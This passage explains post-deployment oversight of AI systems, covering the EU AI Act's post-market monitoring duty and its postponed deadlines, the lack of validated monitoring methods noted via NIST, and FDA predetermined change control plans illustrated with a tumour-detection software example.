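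After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so before the system goes on sale, the provider has to decide what to monitor. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

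These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. There is therefore no record yet of how well the pre-release checks and monitoring work together. The Act also sets no maximum failure rate, so providers have to choose and justify their own pass marks.

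Mondaq's legal commentary *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* describes a gap between the binding duty to monitor AI systems in use and the methods available for doing so. It says that, according to NIST, no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes exist for this monitoring. Rao and colleagues make a weaker claim in the NIST document itself, calling best practices and validated methods "nascent".

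In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits with its application. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as long as it follows the protocol. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

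Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours in X-ray images. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of cases and raises no more false alarms than the old one. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that found only 93%, or one that also detected fractures, which the plan doesn't cover. The FDA approves the test and the pass mark once, and the manufacturer applies them to each version, much as a team defines its canary test before seeing the results.

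The plans are optional and were part of a wider shift in 2026. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States all spent the year moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. A model that performed well at one hospital may do worse at another with different patients and data, and the decline can go unnoticed for months. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.
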